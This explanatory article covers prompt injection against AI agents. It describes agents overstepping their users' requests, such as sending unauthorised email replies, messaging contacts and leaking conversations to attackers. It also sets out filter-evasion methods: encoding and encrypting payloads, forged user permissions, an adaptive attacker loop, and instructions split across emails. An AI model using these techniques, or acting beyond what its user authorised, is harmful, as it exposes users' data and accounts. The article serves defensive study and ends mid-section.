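# Prompt injection that gets past filters: new techniques and coordinated content aimed at AI agents

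## What is prompt injection, and how do filters try to stop it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that writes by predicting what comes next in the text it has received. The attacker writes text for the model to read, worded so that the model follows it as an instruction. The earliest targets were chatbots and translation tools, where the worst outcome was usually an embarrassing reply. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools (a mailbox, a web browser, a file store), reading what they return and choosing the next step. A hijacked agent can do more harm, such as forwarding private mail or deleting files. Developers therefore screen text with filters, which are checks that score or block text before the agent reads it or acts on it.

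### One agent and one task

Take an agent whose user asks it to summarise today's email. The work runs in a loop:

1. The developer's program assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read. It opens with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and continues with the user's request.
2. The model reads the context and writes a tool call, in effect a request for today's messages.
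3. The program runs the call and adds the tool output, say five emails, to the same context.
4. The model reads everything again, then either calls another tool or writes the summary.

Suppose a stranger sent one of the five emails, and it contains a sentence asking any AI that reads it to include the word "marmalade" in the summary. That sentence is the payload, the planted text that carries the attack. It reaches the agent in the tool output because the user told the agent to read the emails. If "marmalade" appears in the summary, the attack has worked.

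Willison, a programmer who has followed prompt injection since 2022, recorded a more harmful attack by the same route in January 2026 in his running notes, *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*. A user asked the mail program Superhuman to summarise recent messages, and one planted email led Superhuman's AI to submit the contents of dozens of others, including legal and medical ones, to the attacker's online form.

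Databases have a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries fix this by passing the command and the name separately, so the database never interprets the name as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no equivalent way to mark the emails as data. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it, and that process does not separate instructions from data. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix the vulnerability completely.

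Modern systems wrap each part of the context in role tags that identify it as system prompt, user message, tool output or the model's own writing, and developers train models to give tool output no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much those tags affect the model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to identify the tag. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then re-tagged user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four models, the probe still gave those messages a 76–88% probability of being user text, and the probability for "tool" never passed 20%.

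A follow-up experiment connected this to attacks. Ye and colleagues kept one malicious command fixed, varied the text around it in 212 ways, and hid the results in web pages that an agent had to summarise. Over 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2% in the group where the command registered least as user text to 70% where it registered most. The surrounding text could have influenced the model in some other way, though the relation held when they controlled for the role that the text claimed. The four probed models are mid-sized (20 to 120 billion parameters), and it is not known whether the largest commercial models work the same way internally. Still, the result suggests that models use a tag as one of several clues to where text came from, and that an attacker can forge the others.

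### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

People found the problem before agents were common. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company warned OpenAI privately on 3 May 2022 and made the report public that September. In between, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, had the job of translating a sentence into French. The sentence was itself an order to drop the translation and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt, even when the prompt warned it to expect a trick. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name the next day by analogy with SQL injection. (A Twitter user had used the phrase in May, to little notice.)

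Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, published early measurements two months later. They took 35 prompts like those developers were building products on and tried two attacks on GPT-3: goal hijacking, which makes the model print a string of the attacker's choosing, and prompt leaking, which makes it reveal the developer's instructions. Hijacking succeeded in up to 58.6% of trials in the main setting and leaking in up to 23.6%. Small changes to the attack had a considerable effect. Adding ten separator characters before the payload raised hijacking from 43.6% to 58.6%, and hijacking with an inoffensive target string succeeded 70% of the time. The most capable version of GPT-3 was also the easiest to hijack, while attacks on the smallest succeeded in only 13.8% of trials. That pattern dates from 2022, before developers trained models specifically to resist injection, so it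 shouldn't be assumed to hold for current models.

All of these were direct injections, in which the person typing into the system is the attacker. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) coined the term "indirect prompt injection" for text planted in content that a model will later retrieve, so that the attacker never has to use the system. They demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and against applications they built on GPT-4. The attacker might put the text on a web page for a search to find, hide it in a page where readers can't see it, send it by email, or place it in a code repository. They also noticed that some models received retrieved text that had not passed through the input filters vendors applied to what users typed, and they already suspected those filters were brittle.

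Prompt injection is often confused with jailbreaking. Willison (2024), quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, objected to this confusion. In his distinction, jailbreaking tries to defeat a model's safety training, while prompt injection targets an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text. An attack that doesn't involve this joining isn't prompt injection. A survey, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), instead distinguishes the two by their disguise. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request as a harmless one, while an injection disguises ordinary input as a system-level instruction. The two definitions only partly overlap, and a single attack can be both a jailbreak and an injection.

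Because of this distinction, a filter for harmful content can miss a prompt injection. The request in the "marmalade" email is wrong only because of who made it. It asks for nothing dangerous or offensive, so the filter has nothing to detect, and even a model with flawless safety training has no reason to refuse.

### What the attacker controls

Most research on indirect injection uses the same threat model, or set of assumptions about what the attacker can and cannot do. The attacker controls some of the content the agent will read, but not the user's request, the system prompt, the model or the tools. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) write in *Agentic AI Security* that the attacker in a direct injection is the end user, while the attacker in an indirect injection is whoever owns or supplies the outside material.

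The attacker's position is stronger than it sounds, because anyone can send an email and the threat model usually allows more than one. It also doesn't limit how often the attacker may try, or rule out buying a copy of the same product to practise on. The results that researchers report depend heavily on those two allowances. David C recommends assuming that a successful attack could do as much damage as handing the attacker the agent's tools directly.

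### What each kind of filter sees

Keyword rules are the simplest filter. They scan each email for phrases used in past attacks before it passes from the tool to the model, matching characters without interpreting their meaning. David C warns against relying on them because there are endless ways to rephrase an instruction. The rules also flag innocent text, such as a newsletter article about prompt injection.

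A trained classifier usually sits in the same place. It is a smaller model that has learned from labelled examples to score how likely a text is to be an injection. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an early one, Meta's Prompt Guard, which looks for both jailbreaks and indirect injections and has 86 million parameters, very few by current standards. Meta released its successor, Prompt Guard 2, as part of a set of open-source filters with *LlamaFirewall* (2025). A separate group trained another classifier, PIGuard, to avoid flagging harmless text merely because it contains suspicious words such as "ignore". These classifiers need little enough computing power to run on every email. They usually score one passage at a time, without access to the user's request or the other four emails.

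A second language model can also act as a judge. It can check incoming text, but developers often run it after the agent proposes an action and before the tool runs, so that it can compare the action with the user's request. AlignmentCheck, the judge in *LlamaFirewall*, looks for signs that an agent's goal has shifted. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an auto mode in which, according to Willison, a separate model reviews the conversation before each action and blocks actions that exceed the task or seem to come from hostile content. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans in August 2026.

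A judge has far more information to work with than a classifier, but it has two weaknesses. First, it reads text, so an attacker can write text that manipulates it. In an example Willison reproduced in 2022, the planted passage included a note to the detector, which then reported that no injection had taken place. Second, a judge that checks only tool calls will miss any attack that doesn't need one. Our "marmalade" email is such an attack, because the agent has already fetched the mail and only has to include the stray word in its summary.

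The last kind of detector reads the model's internal activity, rather than the wording of the text, while the model processes the context and before it writes anything. The probes of Ye and colleagues show that such a detector could look for tool output that the model internally represents as the user speaking, but the researchers raise detection only as a question for future work. Running such a detector requires access to the model's internals, which most developers who rent a model over the internet don't have.

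All four kinds depend on recognising something about the attack. Other defences restrict what the agent can do no matter what it has read.

### How researchers keep score

Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker succeeds, and it matters which of the two is counted. Willison describes a test, commissioned by Anthropic in July 2026, in which none of 720 attempts drawn from 72 scenarios succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode. That is good evidence about those 72 scenarios but much weaker evidence about others.

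*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) recommends reporting the probability *p* that a given attack succeeds on a single attempt, because an attacker needs only one success. The first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. If *p* is 2% and attempts are independent, that is 50 emails. Sending 50 emails gives about a 64% chance of at least one success, and a 95% chance takes about 149. An attack with a success rate this low may still be practical for someone who sends email in bulk.

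Filters need their own performance measures. For example, a classifier might score nine emails from 0 to 1. The four that contain injections score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and the five harmless ones score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The developer has to pick an operating threshold, the score at which the filter blocks an email. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless emails the filter blocks at that threshold.

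| Operating threshold | Injections caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", summarises the classifier's performance across every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen injection scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here the injection scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Even so, the filter can't catch more than half of the injections without also blocking real mail.

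The rarity of attacks makes this worse. If one email in 1,000 carries an injection, a false-positive rate of just 1% means the filter blocks roughly ten harmless emails for every attack that arrives. Developers who want usable products therefore set thresholds high, so the number to look for is the detection rate at a very low false-positive rate, which an AUROC can hide.

These classifier scores also differ from attack success rates, because an injection that gets past the filter may still fail if the model ignores it. To measure attack success, researchers run complete agents on benchmarks. Two common ones are AgentDojo and InjecAgent. AgentDojo places an agent in simulated settings such as an office mailbox, a bank account and a travel-booking service. It gives the agent ordinary tasks, plants injections in the tool output, and checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether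 the attacker's goal was achieved. InjecAgent is simpler, giving the agent a user request and a prepared tool response that contains an injection. It then records whether the agent calls the tools the attacker wanted, either to harm the user directly or to steal data.

On AgentDojo, *LlamaFirewall* reports an attack success rate of 17.6% with no filter and 1.75% with Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck together. The share of user tasks the agent completed also fell, from 47.7% to 42.7%, a relative drop of about a tenth. Meta's researchers caution that most of the attacks in the AgentDojo set belong to one narrow class, which presents the payload as "important instructions".

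## How can an injected instruction be made to look harmless?

An attacker can get an instruction past a filter by hiding, encoding or encrypting it so that the filter can't read it. The attacker can also leave the text readable but lie about the circumstances, so that the unwanted action looks like something the user has already agreed to. Security researchers demonstrated both methods against commercial agents in 2026. Encoded text is the easier problem because it usually has to be turned back into plain text at some point, and a developer can check it there. A false claim in ordinary English is harder to catch because checking it requires facts that the message doesn't contain.

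### Hidden and encoded text

The oldest disguise is text that people can't see. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, a security blog's account of tests on xAI's chatbot in 2024, mentions hiding text with a suitable font colour. This hides the instruction from the user but usually not from the filter, which works on the extracted characters whatever their colour. Trail of Bits, a security company, found a method that can hide text from both. Many AI products shrink a large picture before passing it to the model, and an attacker can prepare a picture in which words appear only at the smaller size, so a check of the original finds none. The company lists Google Assistant and several Gemini products among the affected systems.

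The picture trick works because the check and the model process different versions of the same file. Encoding creates the same mismatch with text. Suppose the stranger from the earlier example encodes the "marmalade" sentence and adds a polite note explaining that the message needs decoding. A keyword rule finds no known phrase in the encoded text, and a classifier may score it as low risk, because neither decodes it. The agent might decode it, since it is a far more capable model, tries to be helpful, and often has a tool for running code. The instruction then becomes readable only after the filter has checked the message.

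A filter performs one fixed calculation on an email, while an agent may perform any calculation the email leads it to. A developer could add decoders to the filter, but the attacker chooses the encoding, and the filter has to use little enough computation to run on every message.

### Manus: a warning that came too late

Manus is an agent that can read a user's Gmail and run code on its own computer. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes a 2025 attack that took over Manus with undisguised planted text. The text led Manus to open an internal programming server to the internet and send the attacker the server's address and password.

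By 2026 Manus had a safeguard against plain instructions. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, published that October, describes a test by researchers at the security group Salt Labs. They sent an email with a hidden instruction to an account connected to Manus, and Manus told the user that the email was malicious. But the researchers inferred that Manus had started to follow the instruction and stopped only because a security mechanism flagged the action as dangerous.

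So they looked for an instruction that the mechanism wouldn't detect in time. They tried several encodings, including Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits. The one that worked was an obscure way of writing JavaScript using very few different characters. A program written this way looks like noise but still runs, and the easy way to find out what it does is to run it. Manus was apparently trying to decode the email and display the result, and in doing so it ran the code on its server. It warned the user only after the code had run.

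Salt Labs used a single basic JavaScript statement as its payload and saw the output it expected, which shows that a stranger's email could run code inside Manus's working environment. Salt Labs did not demonstrate stealing mail, although an attacker would presumably have tried that next. It reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works, but TechRadar quotes neither Meta nor Manus on the fix.

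### Grok: instructions under encryption

Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes a better-disguised attack with a worse outcome. The security company calls the technique cryptographic context injection, and SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) credits it to the company's researcher Rony Utevsky. The attacker puts encrypted text on a web page, together with the key and a request to decrypt it, and waits for a user to ask Grok to summarise the page. Filters that classify text can't read the hidden text, even with the key on the page, because they don't run the program needed to decrypt it.

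Earlier attacks used simpler codes, such as letter substitutions, which a language model can often decode without running a program. Strong encryption can't be decoded that way, so Grok had to decrypt the instructions in its code sandbox, an isolated space for running programs. The decrypted instructions told Grok to assemble another "decryption key" and open a web address containing it. This key was actually the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and every prompt the user had typed in the conversation. Opening the address sent all of it to the attacker's server. In the demonstration, Grok showed no confirmation prompt or warning.

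Adversa AI also tried the method on Google's Gemini, typing the encrypted text in directly, which makes this a jailbreak and a direct injection. Gemini revealed its system instructions and wrote a passage about an incendiary weapon that its safety filters normally block. It encrypted the passage before displaying it, so its output filter had nothing readable to examine either. No data theft followed, and РБК-Украина's *Grok может слить хакерам ваши чаты* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that relays The Register, attributes this to Gemini's code interpreter being unable to reach outside websites directly. The disguise worked on both products, but the damage depended on what each could do afterwards.

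Adversa AI told xAI about the attack on 3 June 2026, and xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix. Adversa AI wrote again on 4 and 10 August, got no reply, and could still reproduce the theft on 19 August, the day before it published. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI by then, declined to comment, according to РБК-Украина. Adversa AI didn't report the attack to Google because Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. The attack's success rate against Gemini had fallen sharply by August, but Adversa AI couldn't tell whether new filters or a new model had caused the drop.

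SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) relays Adversa AI's account without adding a test of its own. Adversa AI withholds the payload and gives no attack success rate for either product. It also has an interest in the result, because it sells a platform that it says stops such attacks. Its working demonstration, with video, is enough to show that Grok could leak a conversation this way, but is little evidence of how often that would happen.

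Adversa AI also claims that models trust the output of their own code more than text fetched from a web page. Ye and colleagues' findings about role tags make this plausible. But Adversa AI published no comparison of how Grok handled the same instruction in plain text and through the sandbox. The encryption may have mattered only because it got the instruction past the filter.

Either way, the decrypted text came back to Grok as readable tool output, so a developer who filters the sandbox's output as well as incoming web pages gets another chance to catch it. In the Manus case, filtering the output would have been too late, because the decoding was itself the harmful step. Adversa AI advises reviewing pages that combine scrambled text with instructions for decoding it, but never blocking them on that basis, presumably because many legitimate technical pages contain both.

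### False circumstances in plain words

Some attackers both change the form of the text and lie about the circumstances. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports an attack that the security company Zenity presented in August 2026 against Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent. The researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter, and hidden text on the sign-up page led it to message every contact in a logged-in WhatsApp account. Zenity got past Atlas's filters, which were built to catch threats in English, by using another language. It also told the agent that it was working in a test environment with fake WhatsApp users, which would have been a good reason to send the messages if it had been true. OpenAI, which received the findings in January, said it had since strengthened Atlas's protections.

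That story is an example of context manipulation, an attack that supplies false circumstances under which the unwanted action looks proper. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that prompt injection in general is best understood in these terms. The paper borrows contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. In her theory, whether it is proper to share information depends on the norms of the setting as well as on the information itself. For example, a laboratory may properly send a test result to the patient's doctor but not to the patient's employer. The theory describes any such flow of information with five parameters, which the paper applies to anything an agent might do.

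Suppose a caterer emails Maya, asking her to confirm Friday's sandwich order. Maya has asked her agent only to summarize today's mail, and the agent is deciding whether to reply.

| Parameter | What the agent has to establish | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who is asking for the action | The caterer |
| Receiver | Who gets the result | The caterer |
| Subject | Whose information or interests are at stake | Maya and the colleagues she is feeding |
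| Information type | What the agent would disclose or do | Confirm an order |
| Transmission principle | What authority permits it | Maya's request, which covers a summary and nothing else |

The last row makes the reply improper. The caterer might add that Maya has cleared her assistant to confirm lunch orders. People do make such arrangements, and the agent may well be right to reply if Maya has made this one. If she hasn't, the caterer has supplied a false transmission principle. A forged message from Maya would also falsify the sender, since the permission would seem to come from her.

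Older attacks fit the same scheme. An attacker who tells a model to ignore all previous instructions claims authority they lack, and one who forges a system label misstates who is speaking. The scheme is probably flexible enough to describe almost any attack after the fact, so its predictions are a better test of it than its fit with past attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect that as models learn to disregard the familiar phrases, attackers will move towards claims that agents can't check.

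Some reported attacks disguise injected instructions as legitimate content. Trail of Bits used fake security mechanisms, fake system instructions and fake user requests to make Perplexity's browser assistant, Comet, hand over private Gmail data. Ahmed (2026) reported in September that a fake email thread had tricked an AI summarizer without any hidden text. In August, Willison described an exploit of a coding agent that didn't involve the agent following a planted instruction. He called it a "confused environment attack" because the agent's working environment was enough to cause the harm.

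### One clause in 4,200 pairs of emails

To test whether current defences detect a false permission, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair have the same body except for one clause. In one version, that clause asserts authority, for instance by citing a company policy that lets the assistant reply. In the neutral version, it only makes a request or says that an automated reply would be fine. They instructed the model to mention the assistant in both versions, keep their lengths within 15 words of each other, and avoid the phrases that injection classifiers learn to detect.

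The researchers then ran all 8,400 emails through Meta's two classifiers and measured how well the scores separated the versions. Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 had 0.59, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Prompt Guard was slightly more likely to give the higher score to a neutral email than to one with a false claim.

That is a poor result, but a good one was unlikely because the classifiers receive only the email, and whether its claim is false depends on what the user told the agent. A classifier trained on these pairs might well learn to flag any mention of prior approval, including one from an honest caterer.

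Another defence is to train the agent's own model to resist injections, as Meta did with SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared SecAlign with the original Llama model. They gave each model a tool for sending email and one email at a time to process. The user's request either asked only for something like a summary or also allowed replies. The table gives the share of cases in which the model sent an email.

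| User's request | Email | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Read only | Claims authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replies allowed | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replies allowed | Claims authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

In the read-only rows the correct figure is zero, and the model with the security training did far worse than the model without it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian offer two possible reasons, neither of which they tested. The training may have suppressed only reactions to the wording of familiar attacks, or it may have been based on a simpler setting in which outside content never justifies an action, which would conflict with a system prompt that allows some actions.

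The false claim had little effect in this experiment, raising unauthorised sending by 4.2 percentage points for Llama and 3.1 for SecAlign. Both models sent unauthorised replies to neutral emails about half the time or more. The system prompt probably contributed, because it described the model as an autonomous agent and included an instruction to send without asking the user when sending was appropriate. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the two models ignore the limits of a user's request than that a forged permission sways them.

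A separate test measured whether the models report attacks, using 4,300 injections that people had written for LLMail-Inject, a public challenge to attack an email assistant. Neither model sent anything in response to the injections. But when the researchers asked for a summary that flagged suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. Ignoring an attack and reporting it are evidently separate abilities, and a user who never hears about failed attacks can't block the person making them. SecAlign is only one trained model, and other training methods may not have this side effect.

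### An attacker that revises its emails

The ready-made emails rarely worked against a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which sent an unauthorised reply in one of 150 scenarios (0.67%). In an example from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, it flagged the permission as someone else's claim about the user and left the decision to her.

The researchers then automated an adaptive attack, one that an attacker revises against a particular target until it works. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the emails and another played the email assistant. A judge model scored each response and explained what had stopped the assistant from complying, and the attacker then wrote a new version. The researchers ran each of the 150 scenarios three times independently, with up to 15 emails per run, and counted a scenario as a success if any run produced an unauthorised reply. The attack succeeded in 145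 scenarios (96.7%).

Most of the successful emails contained a forged earlier message from the user. The assistant took the quoted words for the user's own and treated them as an instruction. In one run the researchers traced, the forged permission was at first a little too narrow, and the assistant offered to send the reply but didn't. When the attacker made the permission broader and vaguer, the assistant objected that the reply would be a formal record, which a vague arrangement for routine matters didn't cover. The attacker then matched the permission to the request and added that other departments had already replied, and the assistant sent the reply. Throughout, it reasoned quite carefully about what the permission covered but never questioned whether the user had written the message.

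The conditions favoured the attacker, which could read the assistant's system prompt and had up to 45 attempts per scenario. Its instructions already recommended forged quotations, which may be why its first email, sent before any feedback, worked in 61.4% of cases. No equally persistent attacker was tested without contextual integrity, so we can't tell how much the theory contributed to the 96.7%.

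The emails worked on other models without further revision. The best ones written against Claude succeeded 63.3% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 89.3% on its predecessor GPT-5.2 and 92.6% on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks that use strings of odd characters tuned to one model often fail on others. A forged permission transfers better between models, perhaps because any assistant that acts on its user's wishes has to give weight to what looks like the user's own words.

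Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tried an attacker that was told not to invent permission from the user and to argue only that replying was the right thing to do. Such an email might say that silence would harm the user, or that the reply was a formality. These arguments rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attack success rate against GPT-5.2 was 79.0%, but the attacker kept breaking its rules by claiming that the user had agreed, so the researchers don't treat that figure as a firm measurement.

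### Permission that spreads without an attacker

Agents also misjudge permission when nobody is deceiving them. In another of the experiments, a user gave an agent an internal task, such as updating a tracker at a colleague's request. In an email thread, the colleague then asked for the permitted update and also for a message to somebody outside the company, which the user hadn't approved. In Maya's office, a colleague might ask the agent to log the sandwich order and also to confirm it with the caterer.

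Across 100 such scenarios, GPT-5.2 sent the outside email in 65%, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe this as authorisation for one request leaking into the other. One could object that a generous reading of the task wasn't absurd, since the user had listed what the agent was allowed to do but not what it was forbidden to do. Adding a statement that outside communication needed the user's approval cut the rate to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude, and to 12% for GPT-5.2. The leak suggests that an attacker could easily exploit this by putting an unwanted request next to a permitted one, without forging anything.

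Experience of the user's habits also helps models refuse excessive requests. The researchers built 300 conversations in which a user delegated a type of task and a later message asked for something beyond it. With no earlier exchanges, Claude carried out the excessive request 29.9% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. After between one and ten legitimate requests, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. The models still carried out well over 90% of the requests that were within bounds, so they weren't simply becoming reluctant to act. But an attacker who can take part in the early exchanges could teach the agent the wrong habits, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge.

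### Is there always a false story that works?

The "always" in the title of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paper rests on an argument that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also refusing some legitimate requests. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Whether an action is proper depends on facts about the world, such as whether Maya gave her permission.
2. The agent has no direct access to those facts. It has emails, its history with the user and the results of any checks it has made.
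3. An attacker can produce exactly what the agent would have in front of it if the action were proper.
4. Given the same information, the agent has to behave in the same way, or with the same probabilities if its behaviour is partly random.
5. It will therefore sometimes carry out an attack or sometimes refuse a proper request.

Let *p* be the probability that the agent confirms the sandwich order after reading the caterer's email. If Maya never gave permission, the agent wrongly confirms with probability *p*. If she did, it wrongly refuses with probability 1 − *p*. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. An agent that confirms 10% of the time will act on 10% of the false emails and refuse 90% of the true ones.

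Steps 1, 2 and 4 are hard to dispute, and the argument depends almost entirely on step 3. The formal version of that step, in the paper's appendix, is weaker than the claim in the title. The theorem covers only pairs of situations that the agent can't tell apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian write that they haven't proved that such pairs exist in every deployment.

To a filter that reads only one email, a harmful message and a harmless one can look identical. The caterer's sentence is the same string of characters whether it is true or false, so the filter gives it the same score either way, however well it is trained.

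An agent can do more than a filter because it can check whether a message is genuine. In the experiment with the 96.7% success rate, the assistant's only tool was for sending email, so it couldn't check the forged message. A genuine message from the user would normally be in her sent mail, where a stranger can't put anything. An agent that searched there and found no such message should at least be suspicious, and the most common trick in the experiment would probably have worked less well, though nobody has tested this. If Maya gives permission only through a channel that authenticates her, an agent that finds no permission there can conclude that she gave none, so step 3 fails for claims about her permission.

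A cryptographic signature can prove that an email came from the head of finance, but it can't prove that what she says about company policy is correct, or that nobody has taken over her account. Of the five parameters, authentication secures only the sender. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian similarly say that each verification method covers only some of the stories an attacker could invent.

The agent can remove the ambiguity by getting a clear answer from Maya, who is the authority on what she has permitted. The researchers accept this too, and their theorem stops applying to a pair of situations once a trusted source tells the agent whether the action is appropriate. But asking takes away some of the autonomy that made the agent useful, and a question that leaves out important details can get the wrong answer. A Grok user who had to approve opening a web address with a "decryption key" in it might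 have said yes. Adversa AI therefore recommends that a confirmation request show the actual contents of the action, which in that case would have been the user's own conversation. The approval step also needs protection, since Trail of Bits bypassed human approval in three agent platforms and ran commands on them.

The theorem also treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful action as equal errors, but a developer can weight them differently. If a refusal delays Maya by a minute and a false confirmation loses her a contract, she loses little if her agent rejects every permission it can't verify. This policy is sensible for most of the emails in the experiments. Its drawbacks grow when people rely on agents to act while they are away, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect to become more common.

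The hardest cases depend on whether a claim is true, not on what the agent is permitted to do. In an example from the paper, an email asks for a meeting to be confirmed and adds that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. Even if the agent can verify exactly who sent the email and what its user has allowed, it may be unable to tell whether the client exists. The user may not know either, and if the story is true, the client may leave while she finds out.

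## How can several harmless-looking pieces combine into one attack?

In a fragmented injection, an attacker divides an instruction among several items, such as two emails to Maya, and the agent puts the parts together as it works. This is one form of colluding content, the general name for items that one attacker plants to work together. Documents that all repeat one falsehood are another form, but they work differently. Researchers have shown that fragments can redirect some agents, but so far we can mostly only infer whether they also get past the filters that companies use.

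### A stray word in two emails

Suppose Maya asks her agent to summarise 20 emails, and an attacker wants the summary to end with the word "marmalade". The attacker sends her a newsletter that gives "marmalade" as its word of the week, then uses another address to send a note on office style that says summaries end with the word of the week. Neither email mentions both summaries and marmalade. An agent that reads both and assumes the style note applies to its own work will add the word.

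To put this precisely, let *s*(*d*) be the score that a filter gives to a document *d*, and let *θ* be its operating threshold. Let *m* be the combined instruction, written out as one plain sentence. The documents *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ are a fragmented injection against that filter if

*s*(*d*ᵢ) < *θ* for every *i*, while *s*(*m*) ≥ *θ*.

Suppose the filter's threshold is 0.50. The newsletter scores 0.05 and the style note scores 0.20, so the filter passes both emails. It would have blocked a sentence telling an AI to end its summary with "marmalade", which would score 0.90.

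The definition depends on the filter and its threshold. If the developer lowered the threshold to 0.15, the filter would block the style note and stop the attack, but it would probably block many genuine style notes too. The definition also leaves out the agent. Even if both emails get past the filter, the attack fails unless the agent connects them and acts on the result.

*s*(*m*) is the score of the sentence *m* alone. That sentence doesn't appear in either email, so the two emails pasted together might score no higher than 0.20. A filter has to work out the combined request from the emails before it can score that request.

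Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, define fragments by their content instead of their scores. No single fragment can state the whole request ("local incompleteness"), but the fragments together must imply it ("global sufficiency"). A filter can still catch fragments that meet both conditions, because an incomplete sentence may contain a phrase that a classifier has learned to flag.

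### What it costs to check combinations

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a taxonomy of indirect injections, points out that defences that inspect each input independently may miss an attack of this kind. A filter could check the emails in combination, but it doesn't know how many pieces the attacker used, so covering every case means checking all combinations of two or more. Twenty emails form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,555 combinations in total. At a hundredth of a second per check, the pairs take about two seconds, the triples 11 seconds and the full set nearly three hours.

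False alarms are probably a bigger obstacle than computing time. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs, checking 20 harmless emails one at a time produces 0.2 false alarms on average. Checking every pair produces 1.9, and checking every triple produces 11.4, so a harmless mailbox would almost always set off the filter. To get back to 0.2 false alarms on the pairs, the developer would have to set a threshold that flags only about one harmless pair in 1,000, and the filter would catch fewer real attacks.

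Scanning the whole context at once replaces 1,350 checks (of single emails, pairs and triples) with one. That check covers every fragment, and the developer can include the user's request for comparison. But an agent reads in steps, so the filter has to scan again whenever a tool returns something new. If the 20 emails arrive one by one, the filter processes 210 emails' worth of text instead of 20. Two fragments of 20 tokens each also make up only half a percent of an 8,000-token context, and a small classifier trained on short passages may barely react to them. If it does flag the context, the developer still doesn't know which email to remove.

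A filter that reads the whole context still has to infer *m*. To do so reliably, it must be a capable language model, which may cost about as much to run as the agent. Even if the model infers *m* correctly, it may not flag it.

### Models that understand a split request and still comply

People split forbidden requests into parts before they used the technique for prompt injection. In payload splitting, an early form of jailbreak, a user types a request in parts and asks the model to join them before answering. DrAttack, a 2024 jailbreak that Fu and colleagues compare with their own, breaks a harmful prompt into grammatical pieces and uses worked examples to get the model to reassemble them.

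Fu and colleagues wanted to know whether a model refuses a harmful request that it has to infer. They took 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts, and prepared each in four ways. In the control version the whole request appeared as one sentence inside the context. The others divided it:

- between two fragments, for example with the action in one and its target in the other;
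- among three fragments, each needed to interpret the next;
- among four fragments, with a connecting idea that the model had to supply for itself.

The last version is the hardest for a keyword rule to catch. In Maya's case, the newsletter could describe a bitter orange preserve without naming it, so a search for "marmalade" would find nothing in any of her emails.

The researchers either scattered the fragments through public-domain books or presented them without the books. Every prompt ended with the same neutral request to describe the procedure given by the inserted facts. They ran all 1,200 prompts on 15 models. The table shows the average share of responses that did not fulfil the harmful request, so higher is safer.

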